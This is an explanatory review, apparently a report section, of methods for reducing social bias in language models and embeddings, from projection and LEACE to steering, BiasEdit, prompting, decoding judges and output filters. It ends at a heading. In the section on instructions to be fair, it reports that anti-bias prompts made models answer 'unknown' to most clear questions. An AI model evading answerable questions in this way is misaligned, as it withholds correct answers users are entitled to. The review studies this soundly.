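Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose "he" is (5, 4) and "she" is (1, 1). The difference is (4, 3), which has length 5, so v is (0.8, 0.6). If "engineer" is (1, 7), its component along v is 1 × 0.8 + 7 × 0.6 = 5. If "nurse" is (−2, 6), its component is 2. The components of "he" and "she" are 6.4 and 1.4, so "engineer" is nearer to "he" and "nurse" is nearer to "she" along v. Subtracting each word's component along v turns "engineer" into (−3, 4) and "nurse" into (−3.6, 4.8). Both words now have a component of zero, so the gender direction no longer separates them.

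Bolukbasi and colleagues left words such as "mother" and "queen" alone, because gender is part of their meaning. They also adjusted the vectors so that each neutral word was equally close to both members of pairs like "he" and "she".

### What projection leaves behind

In the example, "engineer" and "nurse" still differ after the projection, since one is 5 units from the origin and the other is 6. If most stereotypically male jobs ended up near 5 and most stereotypically female ones near 6, anyone could still tell the two groups apart.

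Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that real embeddings also retain gender information after projection. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest gender bias before projection, half male and half female, and sorted the projected vectors into two clusters without using gender labels. The clusters matched the words' original gender with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before projection. A classifier trained on 1,000 biased words identified the original gender of 88.9% of 4,000 others after projection, down from 98.3% before.

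Projection barely changes the distances between most words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A CV classifier trained on biased hiring decisions could learn to mark down CVs containing one of these words, and then those containing the others, without using an explicitly gendered word.

These figures somewhat overstate how much stereotype remains. The most female-biased words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", whose link with women is not really a stereotype. A classifier trained to detect gender can also pick up information that a hiring model might not use. Still, Gonen and Goldberg showed that a score of zero along the gender direction is poor evidence that the bias is gone.

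They found the same problem in embeddings that other researchers had trained from scratch with a loss designed to keep gender out of most coordinates. The classifier recovered gender from those vectors even more often, for 96.5% of the words. Correcting bias during training instead of afterwards didn't help because both methods defined bias by the same gender direction.

### Removing every linear trace

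One response was to remove many directions instead of one. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a way to do this called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier, which adds up weighted coordinates and compares the total with a threshold, to predict gender from the vectors. It then projects out the direction the classifier used, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

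The directions that the classifiers found worked better than ones chosen by hand. After Ravfogel and colleagues removed ten hand-picked directions, such as "he" minus "she", a linear classifier still identified gender with 80.7% accuracy. After ten rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 54.4%.

After 35 rounds, they repeated Gonen and Goldberg's tests. The clusters no longer matched gender, and men's and women's names no longer differed significantly in their association with career and family words. But a profession's nearest neighbours were still mostly words with the same original gender bias. A small neural network, which can combine coordinates in more complicated ways than a linear classifier, also predicted gender with 85.0% accuracy.

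INLP did reduce extrinsic bias. Ravfogel and colleagues used BERT's vectors for online biographies to predict which of 28 professions each person had. For each profession, they measured the gap between men and women in the true positive rate. The root mean square of these gaps fell from 0.184 to 0.095, while accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. The method trained 300 classifiers, so it could also have removed much information unrelated to gender.

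Much of that removal may have been unnecessary. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found that a single projection, along the difference between the average male and female vectors, hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. It also changed the relations between other words less than INLP did.

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) explained why this works. They proved that no linear classifier can beat guessing if, and only if, every group has the same mean vector. The result holds for classifiers trained with any convex loss, which includes the commonly used ones. With such a loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a group can't be lower than its loss on the group's mean vector. If men and women have the same mean vector, the classifier therefore gains nothing by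 giving different people different scores.

LEACE makes the means equal while changing the vectors as little as possible:

new vector = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

In this formula, μ is the overall mean. W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P picks out the part that correlates with gender, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For an attribute with two groups, the formula removes only one direction. This change is small enough to apply at every layer of a language model, whereas applying INLP at several layers turns the output into gibberish.

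On the biographies, LEACE reduced the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the profession classifier on the edited vectors, the gap widened again to 0.158. LEACE still prevented any linear classifier from detecting gender across the whole dataset, as guaranteed, but that guarantee doesn't cover equal treatment within each profession.

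### What the guarantee does not cover

Two groups can have the same mean vector and still be easy to tell apart. Suppose each person is represented by a single number, which is 0 for all women, −1 for half the men and +1 for the other half. Both groups have a mean of 0, so a linear classifier trained in the usual way gives everyone the same score. But a nonlinear classifier can separate the groups perfectly by checking whether the number is 0.

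The problem within professions is less obvious. Suppose 80 of 100 women are nurses and 20 are surgeons, while 20 of 100 men are nurses and 80 are surgeons. After erasure, a linear score for "surgeon" must have the same average for men and women. It could do so with these values:

| | Nurses | Surgeons | Average over the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Women | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

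The men and women have the same average score, but within each job the women score 0.6 higher. If men and women in the same job scored the same, the men's average would be higher because more of them are surgeons, and the guarantee rules that out.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved this in general. When the attribute and the task are statistically related, any edit that hides the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each task category also removes the linear information needed for the task. This may explain why the gap in the biographies returned after refitting. INLP's designers had partly anticipated the difficulty, and trained each classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession.

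He and colleagues tested LEACE on vectors from image models. They scored each classifier that tried to recover an attribute by how often it ranked a random person with the attribute above a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes and four models, linear classifiers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 on new images after erasure, while small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. The test used image vectors, but the same mathematics applies to text vectors.

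Another version of LEACE equalises the means within each task category instead of overall. In a test on chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung while hiding the presence of a chest tube, which doctors often use to treat the condition. Ordinary LEACE reduced a linear classifier's score on the task from 0.907 to 0.731, but the new version reduced it only to 0.865. After either edit, neural networks could still detect the tube about equally well among patients with the same diagnosis. The within-category version seems the better choice for a hiring tool, where fairness usually means treating equally qualified people alike.

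Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023) tried to block nonlinear classifiers too. In *Shielded Representations*, they trained neural networks to predict the attribute and used the networks' gradients to choose what to project out. This can remove information that a linear method misses, but a different network might still find what remains, as with adversarial training. Belrose and colleagues suspect that blocking every possible classifier would also destroy useful information, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. The results so far fit this conjecture.

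### Steering a working model

The biographies involved a frozen model and a new classifier trained on its vectors. In a chat model, the developer has to change the vectors while the model is processing text. This is called activation steering, because "activation" is another word for the values a model computes at each layer. The developer can add a fixed amount of the bias direction, erase the component along it, or set that component to a chosen value (affine editing). A natural choice is the midpoint between the two groups, which in the earlier example is halfway between 6.4 for "he" and 1.4 for "she":

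| Method | "Engineer" along the gender direction | "Nurse" along the gender direction |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 5 | 2 |
| Adding −1 × v | 4 | 1 |
| Erasing the component | 0 | 0 |
| Setting it to the midpoint | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Adding a constant shifts both words and leaves the gap between them unchanged. Erasing the component closes the gap, but it moves both words to a value well below that of "she", which may have rarely occurred during training. Setting both to the midpoint closes the gap with much smaller changes.

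### Editing the weights

An edit to activations has to run every time someone uses the model. BiasEdit instead changes some of the model's weights permanently. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasEdit*, trained small "editor" networks for this. They started with triples of sentences, such as "Girls tend to be more soft than boys", the same sentence with "determined", and a meaningless version with "fish". For a batch of these, they computed how a change in each selected weight would affect the model's bias, and the editor converted this information into a weight change. The editors learned to minimise

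total loss = debiasing loss + λ × retention loss

The debiasing loss is zero when the model gives the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences equal probability. The retention loss grows if the edit changes the model's probabilities for the meaningless sentence. Without the retention loss, the language modelling score of GPT-2 medium fell by 52 to 62 points, so the model no longer reliably gave meaningful sentences a higher probability than meaningless ones.

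These are the results for Llama 3 8B on StereoSet, with the stereotype scores in the first three columns:

| Method | Gender | Race | Religion | Change in language modelling score (gender, race, religion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 65.0 | 60.9 | |
| Sent-Debias | 68.6 | 65.0 | 59.9 | −0.2, −1.1, −0.7 |
| INLP | 68.2 | 65.2 | 62.2 | −1.4, −0.1, 0.0 |
| BiasEdit | 49.2 | 53.5 | 51.1 | −13.4, −11.8, −10.0 |

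The two projection methods barely changed the model's preferences, while BiasEdit brought them close to neutral. Language ability fell by 10 to 13 points, which Xu and colleagues describe as a small effect, though that is hard to accept. Even so, the combined iCAT score for gender, which rewards both neutrality and coherence, rose from about 53 to 81. The edited Llama model also lost nearly 5 points on a reading comprehension test but did almost as well as before on two other ability tests.

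BiasEdit's near-neutral scores come from a favourable test, because its editors computed their weight changes from batches of the test sentences. The scores show how well BiasEdit corrects sentences it is given, but are weaker evidence of how well it corrects new ones. Results were mixed when the researchers replaced the key words with synonyms. Mistral 7B's gender score on the synonyms rose from 48.2, already close to neutral, to 58.2 after editing.

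### Side effects on other groups

Correcting for one attribute can affect another because their directions in the vector space overlap. Suppose the gender and religion directions both have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.6. Erasing a gender component of 2 also lowers the religion component by 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. The directions for two attributes tend to overlap if the training text often mentions the attributes together, as it might with religion and gender roles.

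In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara measured this spillover in ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They tested four techniques on each model, aiming each technique at gender, profession, race and religion in turn. After each of these 160 experiments, they measured bias on all four attributes, which gave 160 evaluations of the targeted attribute and 480 of the others.

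Two of the techniques erased a bias direction from the model's activations. "Logit steering" did this at the next-to-last layer, and "activation patching" at the last five layers. The others were BiasEdit, applied to the next-to-last layer, and a prompt to avoid stereotypes. All measurements used the part of StereoSet whose options are whole sentences that could follow a context such as "My neighbor is Hispanic".

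The iCAT score improved significantly on the intended target in 33 of 160 experiments (20.6%) and worsened significantly in about 151 of 480 off-target evaluations (31.5%). For some targets, the average score on the target itself also fell. Targeting profession lowered the profession score by 3.16 points on average, while targeting race lowered the race score by 1.70 and the profession score by 3.20.

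The techniques differed considerably in how often they lowered the stereotype score on their target:

| Technique | Share of 40 experiments in which the stereotype score fell |
|---|---|
| BiasEdit | 72.5% |
| Prompt | 45.0% |
| Activation patching | 42.5% |
| Logit steering | 35.0% |

A technique that changed scores at random would lower them about half the time, so only BiasEdit clearly did better than chance. Its effects also varied the most. In one run, it greatly reduced the stereotype score on an attribute it hadn't targeted, but the language modelling score fell by more than 20 points. This table counts any fall in the stereotype score as a success, even one that takes the score below 50, which indicates the opposite bias.

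The other 79.4% of experiments did not necessarily make the target worse, because many of the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Small effects were especially hard to detect for religion, which has only 78 test items, so one changed answer moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points. This sensitivity may partly explain why religion showed both the largest beneficial and the largest harmful spillovers.

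The study also has no control for the general effect of disturbing a model. When Belrose and colleagues removed information about parts of speech from language models, they also erased random directions as a control and found that this had little effect. Without a similar comparison, it is hard to know how much of the spillover comes from entangled ideas about social groups and how much from damage to a small model. The smaller models generally lost more coherence, which suggests that damage played some part.

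The findings are also limited to one English test set, whose items have drawn criticism, and to models of at most 7 billion parameters. But they agree with other evidence that an edit's success depends on which attribute it targets. When Trhlik and colleagues applied INLP to BERT and two smaller models, the version aimed at gender lowered their average bias score, but the one aimed at race didn't and made the models less accurate.

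### An edit that worked for hiring

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, obtained much better results with a similar edit. They gave models 111 real CVs and asked whether to interview each candidate for an information technology job. They varied the name and pronouns on each CV, so any difference in the answers had to come from the candidate's apparent race or gender.

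Four open models had race gaps of less than about 2 percentage points when a simple prompt told them not to discriminate. The researchers then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from Meta's careers page. The race gap in Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points, even though the prompt still told it not to discriminate. Across all models and settings, the gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, so a recruiter who read it wouldn't have noticed the bias.

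To remove the gaps, Karvonen and Marks collected activations from short, artificial decision scenarios about people of different races and genders. At each layer, they computed the difference between the average activations for the two groups and divided each coordinate by its standard deviation. While the model read the CVs, they set the race and gender components of each token's activations to the midpoint between the groups at every layer.

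The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. This is impressive because the directions came from artificial scenarios and the test used real CVs. The edit also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, such as that of Morehouse College, a historically Black institution. Deleting names from the CVs would not have removed this clue.

The loss of general ability varied by model. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 points, Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5, Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. In earlier trials, erasing the directions completely had damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they no longer gave valid answers.

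The edit also changed how many candidates the models accepted. In the simple setting, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. In the realistic setting, it rose from 53.5% to 67.0% for Gemma-3 12B and fell from 39.7% to 32.9% for Mistral. Karvonen and Marks attribute these shifts mainly to correcting bias, but that probably can't explain all of Gemma-3 12B's 13.5-point rise. Closing a 12-point race gap by raising the lower group would increase the average by only 6 points, and closing an equally large gender gap the same way would add another 6. An employer who used the edit would need to check that the model was still as selective as intended.

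### Why the two studies disagree

The most important difference between the studies is probably the goal of the edit. In the hiring test, the two versions of a CV differed only in the clues to race and gender. If the model can't use those clues, it has to give both versions the same answer, so removing information about the group is enough to remove the gap.

Removing group information from a model's representations does not guarantee that its preference on StereoSet will be 50%. If an edit completely removed ethnicity from "My neighbor is Hispanic", the model would still have to prefer either "He doesn't speak English" or "He went to college and is a teacher", and it might choose the first only because it is shorter. BiasEdit trains the model directly for equal preference, which may be why it lowered the stereotype score more often than the two methods that erased a direction.

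The edits also differed. Chand, Baca and Ferrara derived their directions from contrasting phrases such as "He is" and "She is". They erased the components along those directions completely, but only near the end of the network, when earlier layers may already have used the information to form a preference. Karvonen and Marks derived theirs from whole decision scenarios, moved the components to a midpoint and edited every layer.

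Model size may matter too. Karvonen and Marks edited models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. They cite work by Nguyen and Tan, who removed race information from two models with 2 and 3 billion parameters. This reduced bias in decisions by only about half and worked poorly when the prompt was reworded. That study used a different editing method, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of size. A fair test would apply the same edit to small and large models and measure both hiring decisions and stereotypes.

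The success in hiring doesn't rule out spillover, because Karvonen and Marks edited race and gender together and didn't test whether bias by age, religion or disability changed. They also compared only Black candidates with white ones and men with women, in prompts that mostly lacked a detailed job description. All the edited models still received instructions not to discriminate, so the results show only what the edit adds to those instructions.

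The method also requires access to a model's activations, so Karvonen and Marks could not use it on GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they could reach only through prompts. These models had race gaps of 6 to 9 points with the Meta description.

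## What can prompts, decoding rules and output checks correct?

A company that cannot access a model's activations or weights can still change the prompt and check or rewrite an answer before anyone reads it. If the service also provides the model's word probabilities, the company can change how the system picks each word.

Prompts, decoding rules and output checks are popular because they work on closed models and are quick to change. Rewording a prompt takes minutes, while retraining even a small model takes hours. A company can also set them separately for each product. For example, a tool for novelists can allow a villain to express prejudices that should never appear in a hiring tool's output. But these methods leave the model itself unchanged, so every other product built on it needs its own correction.

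### Instructions to be fair

An instruction not to discriminate is very easy to add, but its effect depends on the rest of the prompt. Karvonen and Marks tested four versions, from a brief reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles for hiring. The race and gender gaps they found with realistic prompts are averages over all four versions, so the gaps can't be due to one badly worded instruction.

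*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a similar weakness in a Japanese corporate setting. Five models favoured female candidates, even when the prompt told them to disregard the candidate's name and gender. Deleting the name worked much better than this instruction and removed nearly all of the effect, though other clues in a CV can remain.

Instructions can also make a model evasive. One question in the BBQ test, for example, is whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone. In half of the questions, the text doesn't include the answer, so the correct response is "unknown". In the other half it does, for instance by mentioning that the grandson was struggling with the app.

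Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*, added a short anti-bias phrase to such questions. Mistral 7B then correctly answered "unknown" to 90.0% of the unclear questions, up from 35.9%. But on the clear questions its accuracy fell from 77.3% to 17.1%, because it now answered "unknown" 77.1% of the time. The standard bias score for the clear questions nevertheless improved, from 4.7% to 3.1%, because the score ignores those answers:

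bias score = 2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers except "unknown") − 1

A model that answered "unknown" to 98 of 100 clear questions and split the other two evenly would get a perfect score of 0.

The models are probably evasive because they misjudge what counts as bias. When Yang and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B whether answers were biased, it labelled over 90% of the unbiased ones as biased. If a model can't distinguish a stereotype from a conclusion the text supports, an instruction to avoid stereotypes will suppress both. These models date from 2023, but the researchers found similar evasion in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B.

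### Self-revision and several viewpoints

In self-revision, the model answers a question, then receives its own answer with a request to check it for bias. *Thinking Fair and Slow* (2024) ranked self-revision above a plain instruction but below a prompt that explained why a bias should be avoided.

*Multi-Persona Thinking for Bias Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) extends self-revision to several viewpoints. For the phone question, the model answers once as a grandfather, once as a grandson and once as a neutral member of the public. In each of three further rounds, it reads all three answers and revises each from its original viewpoint. Finally, it drops the personas, reads the last three answers and gives its own.

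The table shows results on BBQ for two sizes of Llama 3.1. The bias columns average two gaps. For unclear questions, the gap is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that go against the stereotype. For clear questions, it is the difference in accuracy between questions whose answer fits the stereotype and those whose answer contradicts it.

| Method | 8B: unclear questions correct | 8B: clear questions correct | 8B: bias | 70B: unclear questions correct | 70B: clear questions correct | 70B: bias |
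|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 60.1% | 90.0% | 0.074 | 91.9% | 86.8% | 0.031 |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 62.2% | 88.1% | 0.078 | 89.8% | 76.7% | 0.014 |
| Self-revision | 83.2% | 81.0% | 0.070 | 98.5% | 79.3% | 0.019 |
| Multi-Persona Thinking | 90.5% | 87.6% | 0.058 | 98.6% | 87.1% | 0.005 |

Multi-Persona Thinking greatly improved the smaller model's answers to unclear questions without making it nearly as evasive as self-revision did. The method needed a neutral persona as well as the two opposing ones. Without the neutral persona, average accuracy fell from 89.0% to 77.8% and bias rose from 0.056 to 0.075. Multi-Persona Thinking also slightly increased the smaller model's bias on clear questions, from 0.071 to 0.088, which the average does not show.

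The larger model with an ordinary prompt showed less bias than the smaller model did with any of these methods. But when the prompt told the larger model to avoid bias, its answers still became evasive, and its score on clear questions fell by 10 points.

Multi-Persona Thinking with three rounds of revision needs 13 responses for every question. It also requires a list of groups to simulate, which BBQ supplies but a real request to a chatbot usually doesn't. Chen and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions, so it is unclear how well the method works when a model writes a letter or a story.

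### Self-Debias

Self-Debias lowers the probability of words that become more likely when a description of biased text is added to the prompt. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) chose this method over asking for unbiased text because language models of the time often misunderstood negation. Describing the next text as "not racist" in a prompt also makes text about race more likely, since people rarely describe text that way when it is about something else.

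The model computes the probability of each possible next word twice. The first time it sees only the ordinary text. The second time, the text follows a description such as "The following text discriminates against people because of their gender". For each word w,

difference(w) = P(w after the text alone) − P(w after the description and the text)

If the difference is zero or positive, the word keeps its probability. If it is negative, the method multiplies the probability by e^(λ × difference), where λ sets the strength of the correction. The method then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

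Suppose the text is "The nurse said that" and only three words can follow:

| | "she" | "he" | "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the text alone | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Probability after the description and the text | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Difference | −0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Multiplier at λ = 10 | 0.37 | 1 | 1 |
| New probability at λ = 10 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| New probability at λ = 50 | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

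At λ = 10, the multiplier for "she" is e^(−1), or 0.37, which lowers 0.60 to 0.22. The three numbers then add up to 0.62, and dividing each by 0.62 gives the new probabilities. At λ = 50, the probability of "she" falls close to zero, even with the minimum multiplier of 0.01 that the researchers used. The formula isn't designed to make the probabilities equal, so a high λ can replace one skew with another.

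Schick and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL on 1,225 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. An automatic classifier checked the continuations for six unwanted qualities, such as threats or profanity. The average share flagged for each quality fell from 39.4% without correction to 28.8% when λ, the strength of the correction, was 10, and to 17.6% when it was 100. The stronger setting also raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.5 to 21.4. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. Banning a list of 403 words lowered the average to 27.2%, about the same as the weaker setting, but a ban blocks those words even when they are harmless.

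The effect on social bias was smaller. On CrowS-Pairs, where 50 is neutral, the stereotype score fell from 60.5 to 56.8 for the smaller version of BERT and from 65.5 to 58.8 for RoBERTa, a similar model. For sexual orientation, however, the score rose in all three models tested, from 67.9 to 77.4 in the smaller BERT. One likely reason is that both sentences in a pair can be discriminatory, such as "You can't trust gay guys at all" and the same sentence about straight men. The description then makes both more likely, and the method has no clear basis for favouring either.

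Self-Debias works only if the model can detect the unwanted text. When asked directly whether a text had one of six unwanted qualities, the smallest GPT-2 did no better than chance, while the largest model tested, with 11 billion parameters, was right 87.3% of the time. Accuracy also depended on the prompt's wording, and deleting just the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" badly reduced it in almost every model.

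### A separate model as judge

Raheem (2026), in *Decoding-Time Debiasing via Process Reward Models*, prompted a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to rate each word for fairness and fluency from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini served as a process reward model, which scores each step of an answer (here, each word), whereas an ordinary reward model scores only the whole answer. The method needs only the text that a model returns, so it can work without access to word probabilities.

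Raheem tested three ways of choosing a word. "Best-of-N" generates eight candidates and keeps the one that the judge scores highest. In "Sequential", if a word scores below 0.8 for fairness, the judge explains what is wrong with it, for example that it implies surgeons are men, and the model tries again, up to five times. In "Constitutional", the model checks its own word against eight written principles and revises the word if it finds a violation.

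The main test had 100 English and 100 Urdu sentences, each with one word missing. They covered gender, race, religion, disability, age, appearance, class and nationality. Each cell below gives the average fairness score, then the average fluency score.

| Model and language | No correction | Best-of-N | Constitutional | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, English | 0.52 / 0.95 | 0.57 / 0.99 | 0.76 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.99 |
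| GPT-4o-mini, Urdu | 0.61 / 0.90 | 0.78 / 0.99 | 0.77 / 0.99 | 0.92 / 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, English | 0.56 / 0.96 | 0.52 / 0.94 | 0.57 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Urdu | 0.58 / 0.73 | 0.60 / 0.66 | 0.60 / 0.70 | 0.84 / 0.94 |
| Gemma 3 4B, English | 0.53 / 0.93 | 0.51 / 0.94 | 0.68 / 0.99 | 0.87 / 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B, Urdu | 0.62 / 0.78 | 0.63 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.94 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, English | 0.53 / 0.84 | 0.51 / 0.91 | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.88 / 0.97 |
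| Qwen 2.5 3B, Urdu | 0.59 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.62 | 0.70 / 0.84 | 0.89 / 0.91 |

The sequential method did best on fairness in every case, and fluency also rose. Best-of-N barely helped the small models. Raheem attributes this to the models producing eight nearly identical candidates.

Sequential's advantage is probably smaller than it looks, because the method revises its output until it passes GPT-4o-mini's check, and GPT-4o-mini also gives the final score. No person rated any of the words, so a high score shows that the output met GPT-4o-mini's criteria, not that the people described would find it fair. The critiques also came from a much stronger model than the three small ones, which may explain why Qwen's Urdu became fluent.

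For open-ended text, each model continued ten English prompts by 20 words, and the correction could run at every word. Most words can't express a stereotype, so Raheem added a gate called Bias Guard. Before each word is added, the model answers yes or no to whether that word could reinforce a stereotype in that context, and the correction runs only if the answer is yes.

GPT-4o-mini's fairness score without the gate rose from 0.46 to about 0.65 with Sequential or Constitutional, while its fluency stayed above 0.78. The small models often failed to continue the sentence coherently, and Llama's fluency fell as low as 0.14 with Best-of-N. Scores improved most on gender prompts, while disability and religion prompts remained difficult. These estimates are imprecise because they come from only ten prompts.

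The gate triggered a correction on 6.5% of Qwen's words, 13% of GPT-4o-mini's, 19.5% of Llama's and 95.5% of Gemma's. With GPT-4o-mini, Sequential needed 1.08 model runs and 1.15 judge runs per word without the gate, and 2.21 and 0.51 with it, so the gate saves money only if a judge run costs at least 1.8 times as much as a model run. The gate also reduced the improvement in fairness. *COFT* (2026), another decoding method that leaves the weights unchanged, sets its thresholds on separate calibration data, which might make a gate like this more reliable.

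### Filters and rewriters

The simplest output check blocks an answer that contains a banned word or that a classifier marks as harmful. Another method generates several answers and returns the least harmful one. A rewriter replaces the biased part of an answer and keeps the rest, sometimes after looking up facts in an external source. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* notes that correction using an external source can miss a bias if the source has nothing relevant, can introduce the source's own errors, and often adds a long delay. A check that needs the complete answer also prevents a chatbot from showing its reply word by word.

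Methods for reducing toxic text can discriminate against minorities by worsening a model's predictions more on text written by or about them. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four such methods to GPT-2. Three acted during or after decoding, and the fourth fine-tuned the model on non-toxic text. One decoding method raised perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in the English typical of white Americans, but 4.3-fold on harmless tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With another, strengthening the correction raised perplexity on African-American English from about three times that on white Americans' English to almost 400 times.

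Human raters found the same pattern in generated text. All four methods made the output less toxic, but the continuations of African-American English prompts lost more quality and often changed the subject. Xu and colleagues traced this to the toxicity labels behind all four methods, which too often marked the dialect as toxic. Many toxic comments attack minorities by name, so the methods also steered the output away from those names.

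GPT-2 is outdated, but filters still have related problems. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters that screen text prompts for image generators. They had GPT-5.4 translate 4,616 prompts from Standard American English into five other kinds of English. One open filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless prompts in Standard American English, 32.4% in African-American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, though it flagged fewer in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service instead missed more harmful prompts in African-American English, catching 26.9% of them compared with 30.0% in Standard American English.

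Random typos that altered the text's vector by the same amount didn't have the same effect, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the errors. Retraining the open filter on equal amounts of each kind of English removed the difference. A filter that checks a model's outputs may therefore need its own training data balanced first.

Filters also flag text about some groups more often than text about others. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested three guardrails, models that screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs, on sentences from the web. Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The other two showed similar gaps. Two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the flagged sentences in a sample of 500, though the sample deliberately included many cases on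 which automatic systems disagreed.

The gap for transgender people may arise because web pages about them contain more sexual or hostile language, rather than because the guardrails treat identical statements differently. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) separated the two explanations by changing only the group named in a sentence. On unmatched sentences, one model, GLM, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. With matched sentences, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of GLM's 13 errors about Black people involved slurs that Black people had reclaimed. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) likewise found that Llama Guard 3 often flagged reclaimed slurs as hate. The result is still unequal for people who use these words, even if the filter treats matched sentences nearly alike.

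Making a filter less sensitive would let more of this speech through, but also more abuse of the same people. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested how well five open systems in eleven languages could separate hateful sentences from harmless ones with similar wording. The systems did worse than an individual native speaker in 51 of the 55 system-language pairs. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed near chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best- and worst-served languages grew.

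### Patterns across many answers

An output check that evaluates each answer separately would miss some discrimination, even if it judged every answer perfectly. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* defines a model as fair to two groups if the average score of its answers is the same for both, and neither average can be calculated from a single answer.

Suppose a screening tool passes 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women with equivalent CVs. Each rejected candidate receives a polite letter citing other candidates' more relevant experience, with no mention of gender. An output check on each letter would correctly find nothing offensive in the 50 sent to women, because the bias is the ten-point gap in pass rates, which is visible only when outcomes are compared across candidates.

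A system that corrects each answer separately can also overcorrect, as one-sided preference training can. One of Raheem's prompts describes nurses looking to a new lead surgeon. The uncorrected model continued with "him", which the judge scored 0.3 for fairness, and Sequential changed it to "her", which scored 1.0. If Sequential made the same change in every story, all the surgeons would be women, and each story would still score 1.0.

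Finding such patterns requires comparing many answers. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this by giving models identical CVs with different names, a method social scientists have long used on human employers. New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. If an audit finds a gap between groups, the employer could adjust the outputs as a whole, for example by setting a different pass mark for each group, but only if it knows which group each applicant belongs to.

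Like an automatic check, a human reviewer who sees one recommendation at a time can miss bias that only shows when recommendations are compared. The reviewer may also trust the model too much. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) cites an experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened CVs with simulated AI advice that favoured some races. Even when the bias was moderate, they followed the advice up to 90% of the time.

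## Does a correction at one stage survive the next?

A filter on a chatbot's answers acts last, so no later step can undo it. A correction to the pretraining text or the base model may not last, because someone will usually fine-tune or prompt the model afterwards. Whether such a correction makes the finished system fairer depends on how much of the base model's bias reaches that system.

### The bias transfer hypothesis

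Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, coined the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that stereotypes learned in pretraining carry over into harmful behaviour on particular tasks after fine-tuning. A related claim is that the pretrained model mostly determines those harms.

If the hypothesis is true, one correction to a base model could improve hundreds of hiring tools and moderation filters built on it. If fine-tuning mostly overwrites what the base model learned, correcting the base model would do little, and each company would have to correct its own fine-tuning data. Either answer would favour a fix at a single stage, but the stage would differ.

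### Fine-tuning a debiased model

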